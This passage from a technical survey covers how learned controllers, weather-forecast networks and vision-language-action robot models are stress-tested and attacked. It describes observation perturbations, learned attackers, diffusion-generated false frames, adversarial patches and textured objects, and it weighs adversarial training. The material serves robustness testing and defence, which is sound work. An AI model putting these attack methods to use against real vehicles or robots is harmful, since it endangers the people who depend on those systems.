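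They compared their method with S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification program, on 20 systems with neural controllers. On the first two, S-TaLiRo needed an average of 12 and 24 simulations, and their method needed 3 on each. They also tried three larger systems without neural controllers, with seven to nine state variables. Their method used 15 to 29 simulations on these, and S-TaLiRo used 112 to 150. But the average robustness value was negative for only one of the three systems with their method, and for none with S-TaLiRo.

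These counts exclude the simulations and computing time used to train the network. For the earlier method of Goyal and Duggirala, training took between 10 and 115 minutes per system, and Goyal and colleagues reduced this by up to 60 percent. Training is worthwhile for an engineer who wants to test many requirements on one system, since the same network works for all of them, but less so if the controller changes every day. The method also searches only over initial states, not over disturbances during a run.

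### Searching without gradients

Most falsification programs use no gradients and need only a simulator. Besides simulated annealing and CMA-ES, Yang and Ozay's list of methods includes Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the objective function, and random trees, which branch out from states the search has already reached. The annual ARCH competition compares such programs by how often they find violations and how many simulations they need. The steam condenser is now one of its benchmarks. Most entrants use only simulation results, and some fit a simpler model to those results and search that model first.

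The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* has one chapter on falsification by optimisation, which adjusts a whole trajectory at once, and another on falsification by planning, which builds a trajectory step by step. Planning suits long runs because the search can keep a promising beginning and try different continuations.

Adaptive stress testing is a method of the second kind. Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a system that warns aircraft of collisions. A second program chooses the disturbance at each step. It receives a reward if the aircraft collide and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, based on the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Since the logarithms of independent probabilities add up to the logarithm of their product, the program searches for the most likely path to a failure. That path is often more useful to know than the worst failure within an arbitrary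 perturbation budget, but finding it requires a realistic estimate of how likely each disturbance is.

When failures are very rare, the search has few to learn from. Uesato and colleagues addressed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) by using earlier versions of the same controller, saved during training, which fail more often. They trained a network on runs of these versions to predict the probability of failure from the initial conditions, then ran the finished controller where the predicted probability was high. On a simulated humanoid and a driving task, this found failures in minutes to hours, compared with days for random testing.

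The method can also estimate how often the controller would fail in ordinary use. If the search picks a starting condition a thousand times as often as it would normally occur, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The predictions help only if the finished controller fails in the same kinds of situation as its predecessors, so the search could easily miss a new kind of failure.

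### Networks that forecast

Some networks predict a physical system instead of controlling it. GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather 12 hours ahead and then uses its own prediction as the input for the next step. A 15-day forecast takes 30 steps, so an error in the first input can grow as it does in a control loop.

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck attacked this kind of model by altering the weather observations it starts from. They could make it forecast hurricanes, heat waves and heavy rain that were not coming by changing less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, by amounts statistically indistinguishable from ordinary noise. They compare the effort to tampering with the data from a single satellite.

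Meteorologists were solving much the same optimisation problem long before adversarial examples, for a different purpose. They wanted to know which small errors in today's measurements would do most damage to the forecast. In a linear approximation, the answer is the perturbation δ that maximises

‖Mδ‖ / ‖δ‖, where M = A_{T−1} … A₁ A₀

The initial perturbation that grows most in the linearised model is the leading singular vector of the same product of Jacobians that makes long gradients explode. A computer can find it by repeatedly running a perturbation forward through the linearised model and then back through its adjoint. In 1992, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using such perturbations to start a set of slightly different forecasts, whose spread indicates how uncertain the prediction is. It calculated them over about two days, a short enough period for the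 linear approximation to be useful.

Mu and colleagues dropped the linear approximation in 2003. Their conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation solves

maximise ‖F(s₀ + δ) − F(s₀)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where F runs the full forecast model from the initial state s₀. This has the same form as an attack on a classifier with a perturbation budget of ε.

A perturbation budget for a classifier is based on the assumption that small changes to the input leave the correct answer unchanged. This may not hold for a chaotic atmosphere, where a slight difference in today's weather can lead to different weather next week. A large change in the forecast may therefore be the right response to altered measurements. Running a physical weather model from the same altered measurements would help to distinguish a correct response from a flaw in the network. If the physical model's forecast changes just as much,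 the sensitivity is probably a property of the atmosphere. If only the network's forecast changes, the network is probably wrong.

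## How are learned controllers attacked through what they observe?

Attacks that alter only a controller's observations are the attacks on controllers most similar to adversarial examples. They leave the true state of the system unchanged, so any harm comes from how the controller responds. The searches in the last section changed traffic, disturbances or starting states, and most of them followed the effects through a whole run. An attacker who alters only observations can start more simply, by treating each observation as a separate image and attacking it as if the controller were a classifier.

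### One frame at a time

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested such attacks on controllers that play four Atari video games, a standard testbed for reinforcement learning. The controllers received the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so the input had 28,224 values between 0 and 1. The researchers trained each controller with one of three algorithms. TRPO and A3C adjust the probability of each action directly. DQN estimates the total future reward that would follow each action, called its Q-value, and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

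Huang and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to every frame. The method needs a correct label, which a game frame does not have, so they used the action that the controller rated highest, assuming that a well-trained controller is usually right. DQN always takes its top-rated action, so its gradient is zero, like that of the cart-pole controller with its fixed push. They therefore used softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities when computing the perturbation, but left the controller unchanged.

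In many cases, an L-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the average score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, so saving the frame as an ordinary image file would round the perturbation away. The attacker therefore needs access to the numbers between the image processing and the network, which a tester has but an outsider rarely does.

Large changes to a few pixels did even more damage. Huang and colleagues tested an L1 attack, which limits the sum of all the changes, and set that limit to the largest total the L-infinity attack allowed. With an L-infinity limit of 0.001 per value, that total is enough to switch about 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, one such perturbation added a false ball below the real one.

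Perturbations computed for one controller also lowered the scores of others. This was harder to predict than for classifiers, because a controller gathers its own training data by playing, so two controllers may have seen quite different situations. The perturbations worked on controllers trained with the same algorithm from different random initial weights. In most games they also worked, though less well, on controllers trained with a different algorithm.

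### Choosing the moment

An altered frame in Pong matters when the ball is about to reach the paddle and hardly matters when it is on the far side. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore attacked only at selected steps. A run of L steps offers 2ᴸ choices of when to attack, far too many to compare, so they used a rule of thumb based on

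c(s) = highest action probability − lowest action probability

and attacked whenever c exceeded a threshold. A large c means that the controller strongly prefers one action, which they took as a sign that the choice matters. At those steps they used the Carlini and Wagner attack to make the controller take the action it had rated lowest. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25 percent of the steps did as much harm on average as attacking all of them.

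The rule measures the controller's confidence in its action, which can differ from how much reward is at stake. Confidence may be high at a harmless moment or low at a dangerous one.

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the game into a state of their choice. They trained a network to predict the frames that would follow a sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 predicted to end nearest the target, and samples new ones resembling those. After several rounds, it takes the best sequence as its plan. It then perturbs the current frame so that the controller takes the plan's first action, and plans again from the resulting state. In three of the five games, this reached targets up to 40 steps ahead more than 70 percent of the time. The other two games have enemies that move at random, which made the predictions less accurate.

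### Why a large change in action may do little harm

If the actions are continuous, such as the torques at a robot's joints, the obvious per-step attack looks for the observation that changes the current action most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call their version the maximal action difference attack, or MAD. At each step it solves

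maximise (π(ŝ) − π(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(ŝ) − π(s)) over ŝ in B(s)

where s is the true state, ŝ the false observation, π(s) the controller's average action in state s, and B(s) the set of observations that the attacker may report there. Σ describes the random variation that the controller adds to its actions, so a change counts for more where the controller is normally precise. The search is PGD with random noise added to its steps. The noise is necessary because the gradient is zero at ŝ = s, the same problem that TRADES has.

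MAD can miss more damaging attacks, as the damped loop described earlier shows. Sensor errors of +0.05 and −0.05 change the action by the same amount, so MAD ranks them equally. If it picks between them at random, their effects partly cancel. An attacker who reports +0.05 every time changes each action by no more than MAD does, but causes over four times the deviation.

An attacker can instead choose the false observation ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), the future reward after the controller takes action π(ŝ) in the true state s. This looks beyond the current step, but an ordinary Q-value is calculated as if every later observation will be accurate, so the attacker cannot use it to plan a series of errors that build on each other. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the usual version of the attack evaluated Q at the false state instead of the true one, and correcting this made it more successful.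 Many training algorithms produce no Q estimate, and a poor one can misdirect the search, so Zhang and colleagues trained a new estimate on runs of the finished controller, with a penalty if it changed sharply when the action changed slightly. They call the attack that uses this estimate Robust Sarsa.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, to define the worst possible attack. In the standard model, a controller in state s takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a, s′) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. The state-adversarial version adds an attacker, which picks some ŝ from the set B(s) for the controller to observe in place of s. The controller acts on ŝ, but the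 system moves on from the true state s.

Suppose that the controller is fixed, and let V(s) be the total reward it can expect from state s under the worst attack. Then

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the controller takes action a after observing ŝ. The V(s′) on the right already allows for the worst attack at every later step, which the Q-value attack leaves out.

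Reinforcement learning uses almost the same equation to find the best controller, with a maximum over actions in place of the minimum over observations. Finding the best attack on a fixed controller is therefore a reinforcement-learning problem. The controller and the physical system make up the attacker's environment. The attacker's action is the observation it reports, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. Standard theory guarantees that a best attack exists and that it needs neither randomness nor memory. If there are only a few states, a computer can find this attack by starting from any guess for V and applying the equation repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less.

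In a follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined this with a controller that moves around a small grid with a goal and several traps. The controller was a lookup table with no neural network, and it always reached the goal when its observations were accurate. An attacker who could report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one repeatedly sent it into a trap. A controller's plan can therefore make it vulnerable even without a neural network. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) compare this to choosing between two bridges across a valley. The short, narrow bridge is better in clear weather, and the longer, wider one is better in fog. Making a network less sensitive to its input would not by itself change which bridge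 the controller takes.

### Why there may be no best controller

An ordinary decision process always has a memoryless controller that is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that there may be no such controller when an attacker can change what the controller observes. Their example has three states arranged in a ring, and the controller can stay where it is or move on to the next state. It receives a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so the largest possible total is 100. The attacker can report any state as any other. The table gives the totals under the worst attack.

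| Controller | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The controller in the top row earns 100 from every state if its observations are accurate. The attacker ruins its performance by reporting state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The other two controllers ignore their observations, so the attacker cannot affect them.

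To be best from every starting state, a controller without memory would have to match the 100 that always staying earns from states 2 and 3. It must then stay whenever it observes 2 or 3, and also whenever it observes 1, because the attacker could report state 1 in their place. But always staying earns nothing from state 1, where tossing a coin earns 50, so no controller without memory is best from every start. The proof doesn't apply if the designer knows how often each starting state occurs and wants only the highest average. Some controller then achieves it, and with equal frequencies always staying (67) beats tossing a coin (50).

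Giving the controller memory can also help. On the grid, Zhang and colleagues computed a controller that used past observations, and it almost eliminated the effect of the attack. However, they computed it for one fixed attacker, and an attacker that adapted to the new controller might do better.

### Attackers that learn

Real controllers have too many states for an exact calculation, so in the 2021 paper Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network as the attacker. At each step, the attacker receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which is clipped to the budget. The controller acts on the altered observation, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the controller's. They trained the attackers with PPO, the same algorithm used to train the controllers.

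An attacker that learns by trial and error needs no gradients from the controller or the physics, so it avoids the exploding gradients of long runs. It also learns a rule that can respond to any state, whereas a falsification search usually produces a single failing run. However, the attacker has to output a number for every value in the observation. For an Atari controller, it has to learn to set thousands of pixels.

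Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, made the problem smaller by splitting the attack into two steps. A learned "director" chooses the direction in which to push the controller's action, and a gradient search then finds the perturbation within the budget that pushes the action furthest in that direction. In an Atari game, the director only has to choose one of at most 18 actions, and the gradient search is an ordinary targeted attack. Sun and colleagues proved that the split does not weaken the best possible attack, because there is always a best attack that pushes as far as possible in some direction. The proof assumes that the director and the gradient search are both perfect. The method also needs white-box access, which the purely learned attacker does not.

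They tested it on the simulated walking robots that Zhang and colleagues had used, with the same controllers and L-infinity budgets. The table gives the average total reward over 50 runs.

| | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed values | 11 | 17 | 17 | 111 |
| Budget | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No attack | 3167 | 4472 | 7117 | 5687 |
| Random noise | 2101 | 3007 | 5486 | 5261 |
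| MAD (per-step gradient) | 1410 | 2869 | 1836 | 1759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned attacker | 636 | 1086 | −660 | −872 |
| Learned director with gradient | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2580 |

Both learned methods did more harm than MAD on every robot. In examples from Ant and HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa made the robots stop, which may be the safe outcome for a real machine. The learned attacker instead made them move backwards, which is why their rewards are negative.

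The comparison somewhat favours the learned attacker and Robust Sarsa, because Zhang and colleagues tried many settings for each and reported the lowest reward. A tester would do the same, since only the worst case matters, but a single training run may produce a weaker attacker. On HalfCheetah, the purely learned attacker did slightly better than the combined method, so the proof about perfect directors does not establish which method is better after limited training.

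As noted earlier, under the linear account of adversarial examples, a directed search should gain less over random noise when a controller has few inputs. Random noise caused 61 percent of the loss that MAD caused on Hopper, which has 11 inputs, and 11 percent on Ant, which has 111. This fits the prediction, but the number of inputs cannot be the only factor, because the figures were 91 percent on Walker and 31 percent on HalfCheetah, which both have 17 inputs.

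On Atari games, the purely learned attacker had almost no effect with the same amount of training. Against a DQN controller for Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, it lowered the score from 21 to 20. A per-step gradient attack lowered it to −10, and the combined method lowered it to −21, the lowest score the game allows. The combined method's advantage over per-step attacks was smaller on Seaquest, where it lowered the DQN controller's score from 10,650 to 2,304 and the best per-step attack lowered it to 2,337.

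A weak attack can make a controller look robust, just as it can a classifier. Zhang and colleagues had trained one Ant controller to keep its actions steady when its observations changed slightly. Its reward was 4,292 without an attack and 4,662 under MAD, so testing with MAD alone would have found no weakness. The learned attacker reduced the reward to 2,511, and the combined method reduced it to −1,296.

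### Changing what the picture shows

All these attacks keep the false observation within a small distance of the true one. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that recent defences for image-based controllers work largely because of this limit. Even with a limit of 15/255, a pedestrian remains visible in the same place, and a defence that cleans up the image can remove the noise.

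The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. The model is trained on ordinary runs to produce a plausible next frame from the preceding frames and actions. During an attack, each denoising step also follows a gradient that lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)), which moves the image towards one that makes the controller choose a bad action. A second gradient keeps the image realistic by reducing the error of another network, which is trained to reproduce ordinary frames and reproduces unusual ones badly.

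One version of SHIFT starts from the true history and alters details, for example by removing the pedestrians from a crossing. The other continues from its own earlier false frames and builds an imaginary run, for example one in which the car has already passed the crossing. Sun and colleagues tested both versions on games and on AirSim, a driving simulator. An ordinary AirSim controller scored 40.3 without an attack, 9.8 under the first version and 6.2 under the second. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, a defended controller that cleans each frame scored 29.0 under PGD with a budget of 15/255, 21.8 under the first version of SHIFT and 10.6 under the second.

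It is less clear what a tester learns from such a failure. A perturbation budget is meant to keep the correct answer the same, but SHIFT deliberately changes that answer. If the camera image shows an empty crossing, driving on is the right response to it, and no improvement to the network could recover a pedestrian who is missing from the image. The attack is better understood as a test of whether the whole system can detect tampering, either with a second sensor or by comparing the image with earlier frames.

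Sun and colleagues describe a conflict between an attacker's goals that may help a defender. The attacker wants false frames that change the meaning of the scene, agree with what the controller saw before, and stay close to reality, but current attacks achieve only two of these. A pedestrian who vanishes between frames contradicts the earlier frames, while a fabricated run differs so much from reality that one true observation would expose it.

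### Robots that imitate and follow instructions

Many newer robot controllers learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. In behaviour cloning, a network learns to copy the actions a person took in each situation. The network has no reward or Q-value for an attacker to lower, so the attacker has to optimise something else, such as the error in the action. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five methods of learning from demonstrations, from plain behaviour cloning to Diffusion Policy, which generates actions with a diffusion model. Most were highly vulnerable, and perturbations made for one method also worked on others.

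Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to pick up a cup, and output the robot's movements. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed a patch to place in the camera's view. They optimised it to change the model's internal representation of the image as much as possible and to weaken the match between that representation and the instruction's. The search doesn't use the robot's actions, so the attacker does not have to know which robot arm the model controls. But this objective is even less directly related to harm than MAD's, since a large internal change may have little effect on the movement.

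An attacker can also alter the instruction that the controller receives. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) presents attacks that alter the text, the image, or the correspondence between the two.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a sphere with an optimised surface texture in the robot's view instead of altering its images. The optimisation targeted the planned trajectory and task completion as well as individual actions. They tested the sphere in simulation and on real robots. It lowered the average task success of two models, Pi0 and RDT, by 31.2 to 39.9 percent, and success fell almost to zero in complex scenes.

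A textured sphere gives the attacker far less control than the state-adversarial process allows. The attacker has to fix the texture in advance, and it has to work from every angle as the robot moves, whereas an attacker who can alter the image data can compute a new perturbation for each frame. Failures caused by real objects are therefore more worrying than equally frequent failures caused by altered pixels. Any unfamiliar object might distract a robot, so the natural comparison is with a plain sphere in the same place.

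### Budgets in metres and degrees

A walking robot observes angles, heights and speeds, so a single epsilon makes sense only if they are rescaled, as with the cart and pole. Zhang and colleagues applied epsilon to normalised observations, which usually means each value is divided by its standard deviation in the training data. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 radians for a joint's angle and 5 radians per second for its speed. An epsilon of 0.15 then allows errors of up to 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) in the angle and 0.75 radians per second in the speed.

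Normalisation makes the numbers comparable, but it ties the budget to how much the robot moves rather than how accurate its sensors are. A robot that swings its legs widely gets a larger error in degrees than one that shuffles, even if both have the same sensors. If two controllers are each normalised with their own training data, the same epsilon may give one of them a harder test. Budgets also differ greatly between tasks: Zhang and colleagues used 0.05 for Walker and 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. An error of 1.5 standard deviations is not a small perturbation, because it is larger than most of a sensor's normal variation.

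A norm budget also permits errors that a real sensor would be unlikely to make. An attacker can switch from the largest allowed positive error at one step to the largest negative error at the next, whereas a satellite positioning error tends to drift slowly. The attacker can also make the reported position move left while the reported velocity points right. The test is therefore too severe in some respects, and a simple consistency check could catch many of these attacks.

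The state-adversarial process allows B(s) to be any set, not only one defined by a norm, so a tester can give each sensor its own limit in its own units, taken from its specification or from measurements. The tester can also limit how fast the error changes. The attacker then has to know the previous error, but adding that error to the state makes the search an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem again.

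Nakanishi and colleagues replace the hard limit with a penalty that grows as the attacker's choices depart from an assumed distribution of errors, much as adaptive stress testing penalises unlikely disturbances. They assume that all errors within the usual box are equally likely, but an engineer could instead use the distribution of errors recorded from a real sensor.

Stating the error in physical units also makes the result easier to use. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from satellite positioning and hits a wall because its estimated position is slightly wrong. An engineer can compare a two-metre error that causes a crash with the receiver's accuracy and the width of the road, but can do little with an epsilon of 0.15.

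## Does adversarial training make controllers more reliable?

A developer can train a controller, like a classifier, on the attacks that make it fail. Disturbance training uses attacks that change the system's true state, for instance by pushing a robot, while observation training uses attacks that change only what the controller observes. A controller may benefit from one kind of training and remain vulnerable to the other kind of attack, so the evidence for each kind of training has to be judged separately.

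### A game between controller and disturbance

Disturbance training is older than adversarial examples. In the 1980s engineers developed H-infinity control, which designs a controller for the worst disturbance instead of a typical one. Engineers can treat the design problem as a game in which the controller tries to keep a penalty low while an opponent chooses disturbances to raise it.

Take a system that should stay at zero, and let x be its deviation, u the controller's action and w the disturbance:

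xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

The controller minimises, and the disturbance maximises, the sum over all steps of

xₜ² + uₜ² − γ²wₜ²

The first two terms penalise the controller for deviation and effort. The third penalises the adversary for the size of the disturbance, with weight γ². (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor in the last section.) A lower weight makes the adversary stronger. The penalty limits the disturbance as a perturbation budget would, except that it allows a large disturbance if it does enough harm.

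Suppose that the total comes to Px² when the system starts at x and both sides choose perfectly. Then

Px² = min over u, max over w of [ x² + u² − γ²w² + P(x + u + w)² ]

Setting the derivatives with respect to u and w to zero gives

P² − P = γ² / (γ² − 1) and u = −(P − 1)x

The controller therefore removes a fixed share of the deviation at each step. This share is its gain, k = P − 1. Without an adversary, the penalty on disturbances is in effect infinite, and the equation becomes P² − P = 1.

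| Price γ² | Gain k | Cost without disturbance | Worst cost per unit of disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 1.731 | 2.477 |
| 2 (limit) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The third column gives the total of x² + u² as the system returns to zero from a deviation of 1. The last column gives the largest total that a disturbance can cause when the system starts at zero, divided by the sum of its squared pushes. For the first two controllers, the worst disturbance is a steady push in one direction. No controller gain brings this ratio below 2, so if the penalty per unit of squared push is less than 2, a disturbance can always add more to the total than the penalty subtracts, and the game has no solution.

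The third column is also the average cost per step under random pushes whose squares average 1. Under these pushes, the most cautious controller therefore has a 24 percent higher average cost than the ordinary one, while its worst case is 45 percent lower. A gain of 0.823 lowers the worst case by 32 percent and raises the average cost under random pushes by only 7 percent.

### Learning both sides of the game

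These calculations require a known linear system. Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead had one program learn to control a pendulum while another learned to disturb it. Near the upright position, where the pendulum is almost linear, the learned controller matched the calculated one. On the harder task of swinging the pendulum up, it still worked after changes in weight and friction that made an ordinary learned controller fail.

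Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural network controllers for simulated walking and swimming robots against a second network, the adversary, which applied forces to chosen parts of the body, such as the feet. They alternated between training the controller against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed controller. When tested without an adversary, the resulting controllers did about as well as ordinary ones or better. They also held up better when the robot's mass or the ground's friction differed from training, although the adversary had never changed either. Training on forces may have carried over because a heavier body behaves much like a lighter one with an extra force on it.

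Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that this alternation can make even a linear system unstable. The example above illustrates how. Suppose the penalty on the disturbance is set at 3 and training starts from the ordinary controller, which has a gain of 0.618. A disturbance that always pushes outwards by 0.618 times the deviation cancels the correction exactly, so the deviation never shrinks. Each step adds 1.382x² to the controller's penalty and 1.146x² to the disturbance's, so the disturbance's advantage grows without limit. The controller's best reply is a gain of 1.209, which overshoots the target. A disturbance that alternates its direction can then keep the deviation switching sides forever, again to its advantage, and the controller's best reply to that is a gain of only 0.106. The solution of the game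 is a gain of 0.823, and the controller's successive gains jump from one side of it to the other.

They proved that a more careful procedure converges. It starts with a controller that already withstands the adversary, which in this example means a gain between 0.707 and 1.129, and fully solves the adversary's problem before each controller update. The proof does not cover starting from an untrained network, as developers of walking robots usually do.

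### Disturbance training in a network and on a robot

A congestion controller decides how much data a computer sends before it waits for acknowledgements. Sending too little wastes bandwidth, and sending too much creates queues. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to vary a link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second, with a limit on how abruptly the bandwidth could change. The attacker earned more reward when the controller used less of the available bandwidth, but lost reward if queues became shorter than usual, because low use with short queues may be a reasonable choice.

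Orca, a learned congestion controller, used 85.49 percent of the bandwidth on the worst pattern that its attacker found, compared with 95.58 percent on random patterns within the same limits. Chen and colleagues then trained Orca further, selecting adversarial patterns a fifth of the time. Bandwidth use on that worst pattern rose to 91.66 percent. On ordinary patterns, bandwidth use stayed within about a percentage point of its earlier level, but in one of the two standard test sets the average queuing delay rose by nearly half, from 14.18 to 21.03 milliseconds.

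Chen and colleagues tested the retrained controller on a pattern made for the version before retraining, which is an easier test than a new attacker. Even the original attacker had missed the worst case, since a pattern made for another controller, TCP Illinois, had cut Orca's use of the bandwidth further, to 83.45 percent.

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi et al., 2024) attacked controllers for four-legged robots that were already robust by the usual tests. Learned attackers combined false sensor readings with pushes and unusual steering commands to make the controllers fail, both in simulation and on a real robot. Training a controller further on these attacks made it more robust. Because this training mixed disturbances with false observations, the improvement doesn't show that training on either one alone would help.

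### Observation training on a robot that follows people

The best-known negative results concern observation training. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network detects the hand gestures that switch the robot on and off in images from a camera. Another uses a laser scan of 541 distances to choose one of seven movements.

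Lechner and colleagues trained the gesture network with the fast gradient sign method at budgets of 0, 1 and 2 brightness levels, and tested each version in seven scenarios. The three versions wrongly switched the robot on or off 2, 2 and 18 times, respectively. But at a budget of 2, the network classified only 32.5 percent of the attacked training images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among three classes. The researchers had retrained only the last few layers of a large photograph classifier, which left it little scope to learn new features. The 18 errors may therefore be the result of failed training, and so be weak evidence of how much successful adversarial training harms reliability.

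Training for the laser network used sets of scans instead of small perturbations. Each set contained all the possible scans with an object less than 20 centimetres away in some direction ahead, and the network was trained not to output "forward" for any of them. Training lowered a calculated upper bound on the worst loss, which provided a guarantee. The ordinary network completed all seven test courses, while networks trained on three increasingly strict versions of the rule completed five, four and none, in order of strictness. However, an attack could make the ordinary network drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres in front of it, and the other three were provably immune to this.

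Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. In a transient error, the network is wrong at one input and right at all its neighbours. In a systematic error, it is wrong everywhere. In a conditional error, it is wrong on average within one region of inputs and right on average outside it. The difference matters in a closed loop because a robot may recover from an isolated mistake but will repeat a conditional one whenever it meets the same situation. The laser network's errors were conditional. If a mild version of the rule failed on a course, the stricter versions failed there too, and the two milder versions failed only while driving forward, in situations close to the forbidden scans.

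They also prove a theorem that such training tends to cause conditional errors, but its assumptions contain most of the conclusion. Training stops once the worst loss inside the safety sets is at most a threshold δ. The theorem assumes that the training loss is at least δ and that the loss on new data is no lower. The average loss outside the sets must then be at least δ, and so at least as high as the loss inside. Because this compares two groups of inputs to one network, rather than that network with an ordinary one, it cannot establish that the safety training caused the errors outside, for which the test courses are better evidence.

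### Driving through four conditions

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained 456 models using newer training methods and larger networks. In their main experiment, a network steered a simulated car from camera images. They trained several designs at perturbation budgets from 0 to 8 brightness levels and tested each network in 100 runs under each of four conditions. The training data included summer and winter but not autumn or night. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

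Most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs. At the larger budgets, no network drove safely, although a bigger convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, crashed less than the rest. No adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night, and the damage was worst in autumn. Adversarially trained classifiers had a similar weakness in fog.

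Nobody attacked the cars during these runs, so the experiment measured how much adversarial training worsens ordinary driving, but not how many crashes it would prevent under attack.

When the same study repeated the gesture task and retrained every layer, the results were much better. The largest vision transformer, trained at a budget of 8 with an additional method that perturbs the weights, correctly classified 88.9 percent of newly collected images and, under attack, 89.7 percent of a separate validation set. With ordinary training, the same design reached 85.9 percent on the new images and 20.8 percent under attack. Robustness therefore did not reduce this design's accuracy on new images, though a smaller transformer with ordinary training was the most accurate of all on them, at 94.1 percent. Lechner and colleagues concluded that the harm from adversarial training still outweighs the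 improvements by an order of magnitude, which fits the driving results better than these gesture results. The accuracies under attack were measured with a single iterative attack, so they may be too high.

### Training against a learned attacker

Both of Lechner's groups trained networks on recorded examples, so the attack during training targeted only single decisions. Reinforcement learning can include an attacker that plans ahead. In their 2021 paper, Zhang, Chen and colleagues alternated between training a controller and training such an attacker, much as Pinto and colleagues had. Their attacker gave the controller false observations instead of applying forces.

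Nakanishi and colleagues compared this method with two others. The simpler one, smoothing, follows the approach of TRADES and penalises a controller if a slight change in the observation changes its action. The other, their own, needs no separate simulated runs to train the attacker. The attacker gains what the controller loses, so the controller's estimate of future reward is enough to work out which false observations would do most harm.

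Each cell of the table gives the average reward without an attack, then the lowest average under any of eight attacks. PPO and SAC are the underlying training algorithms.

| Training | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 3018 / 871 | 3895 / 540 | 5917 / −128 | 5628 / −404 |
| PPO, smoothing | 3617 / 1528 | 4323 / 281 | 5613 / 2839 | 5543 / 3196 |
| PPO, alternating | 3484 / 1806 | 3948 / 2359 | 5082 / 3504 | 5433 / 2408 |
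| SAC, ordinary | 3199 / 2979 | 5866 / 337 | 10985 / −51 | 6583 / −1953 |
| SAC, smoothing | 3237 / 2947 | 5840 / 5180 | 6350 / 2026 | 6790 / 68 |
| SAC, calculated attacker | 3228 / 2986 | 5604 / 4981 | 5881 / 3584 | 6719 / 2757 |

On most robots, observation training prevented a collapse in performance under attack, but the loss of reward in normal operation varied widely. When trained with the calculated attacker, the SAC controller for HalfCheetah lost 46 percent of its ordinary reward, while the one for Ant lost none.

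Training against a learned attacker did not always work better than smoothing alone, even though the alternating method included the smoothing term on every robot but Walker. Smoothing alone had the better worst-case score for Ant with PPO and for Walker with SAC. Nakanishi and colleagues also tried alternating training with a SAC controller, and its worst-case score was lower than smoothing's on three of the four robots. They suspect that the controller and the attacker are hard to keep in balance, the same difficulty Zhang, Hu and Başar found in the linear game. Each score comes from one controller per method, so small differences mean little.

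The choice of test attack could reverse a conclusion. The smoothed PPO controller for Walker scored 4,101 against an attacker trained with PPO and 293 against one trained with SAC.

### How strong the training attack should be

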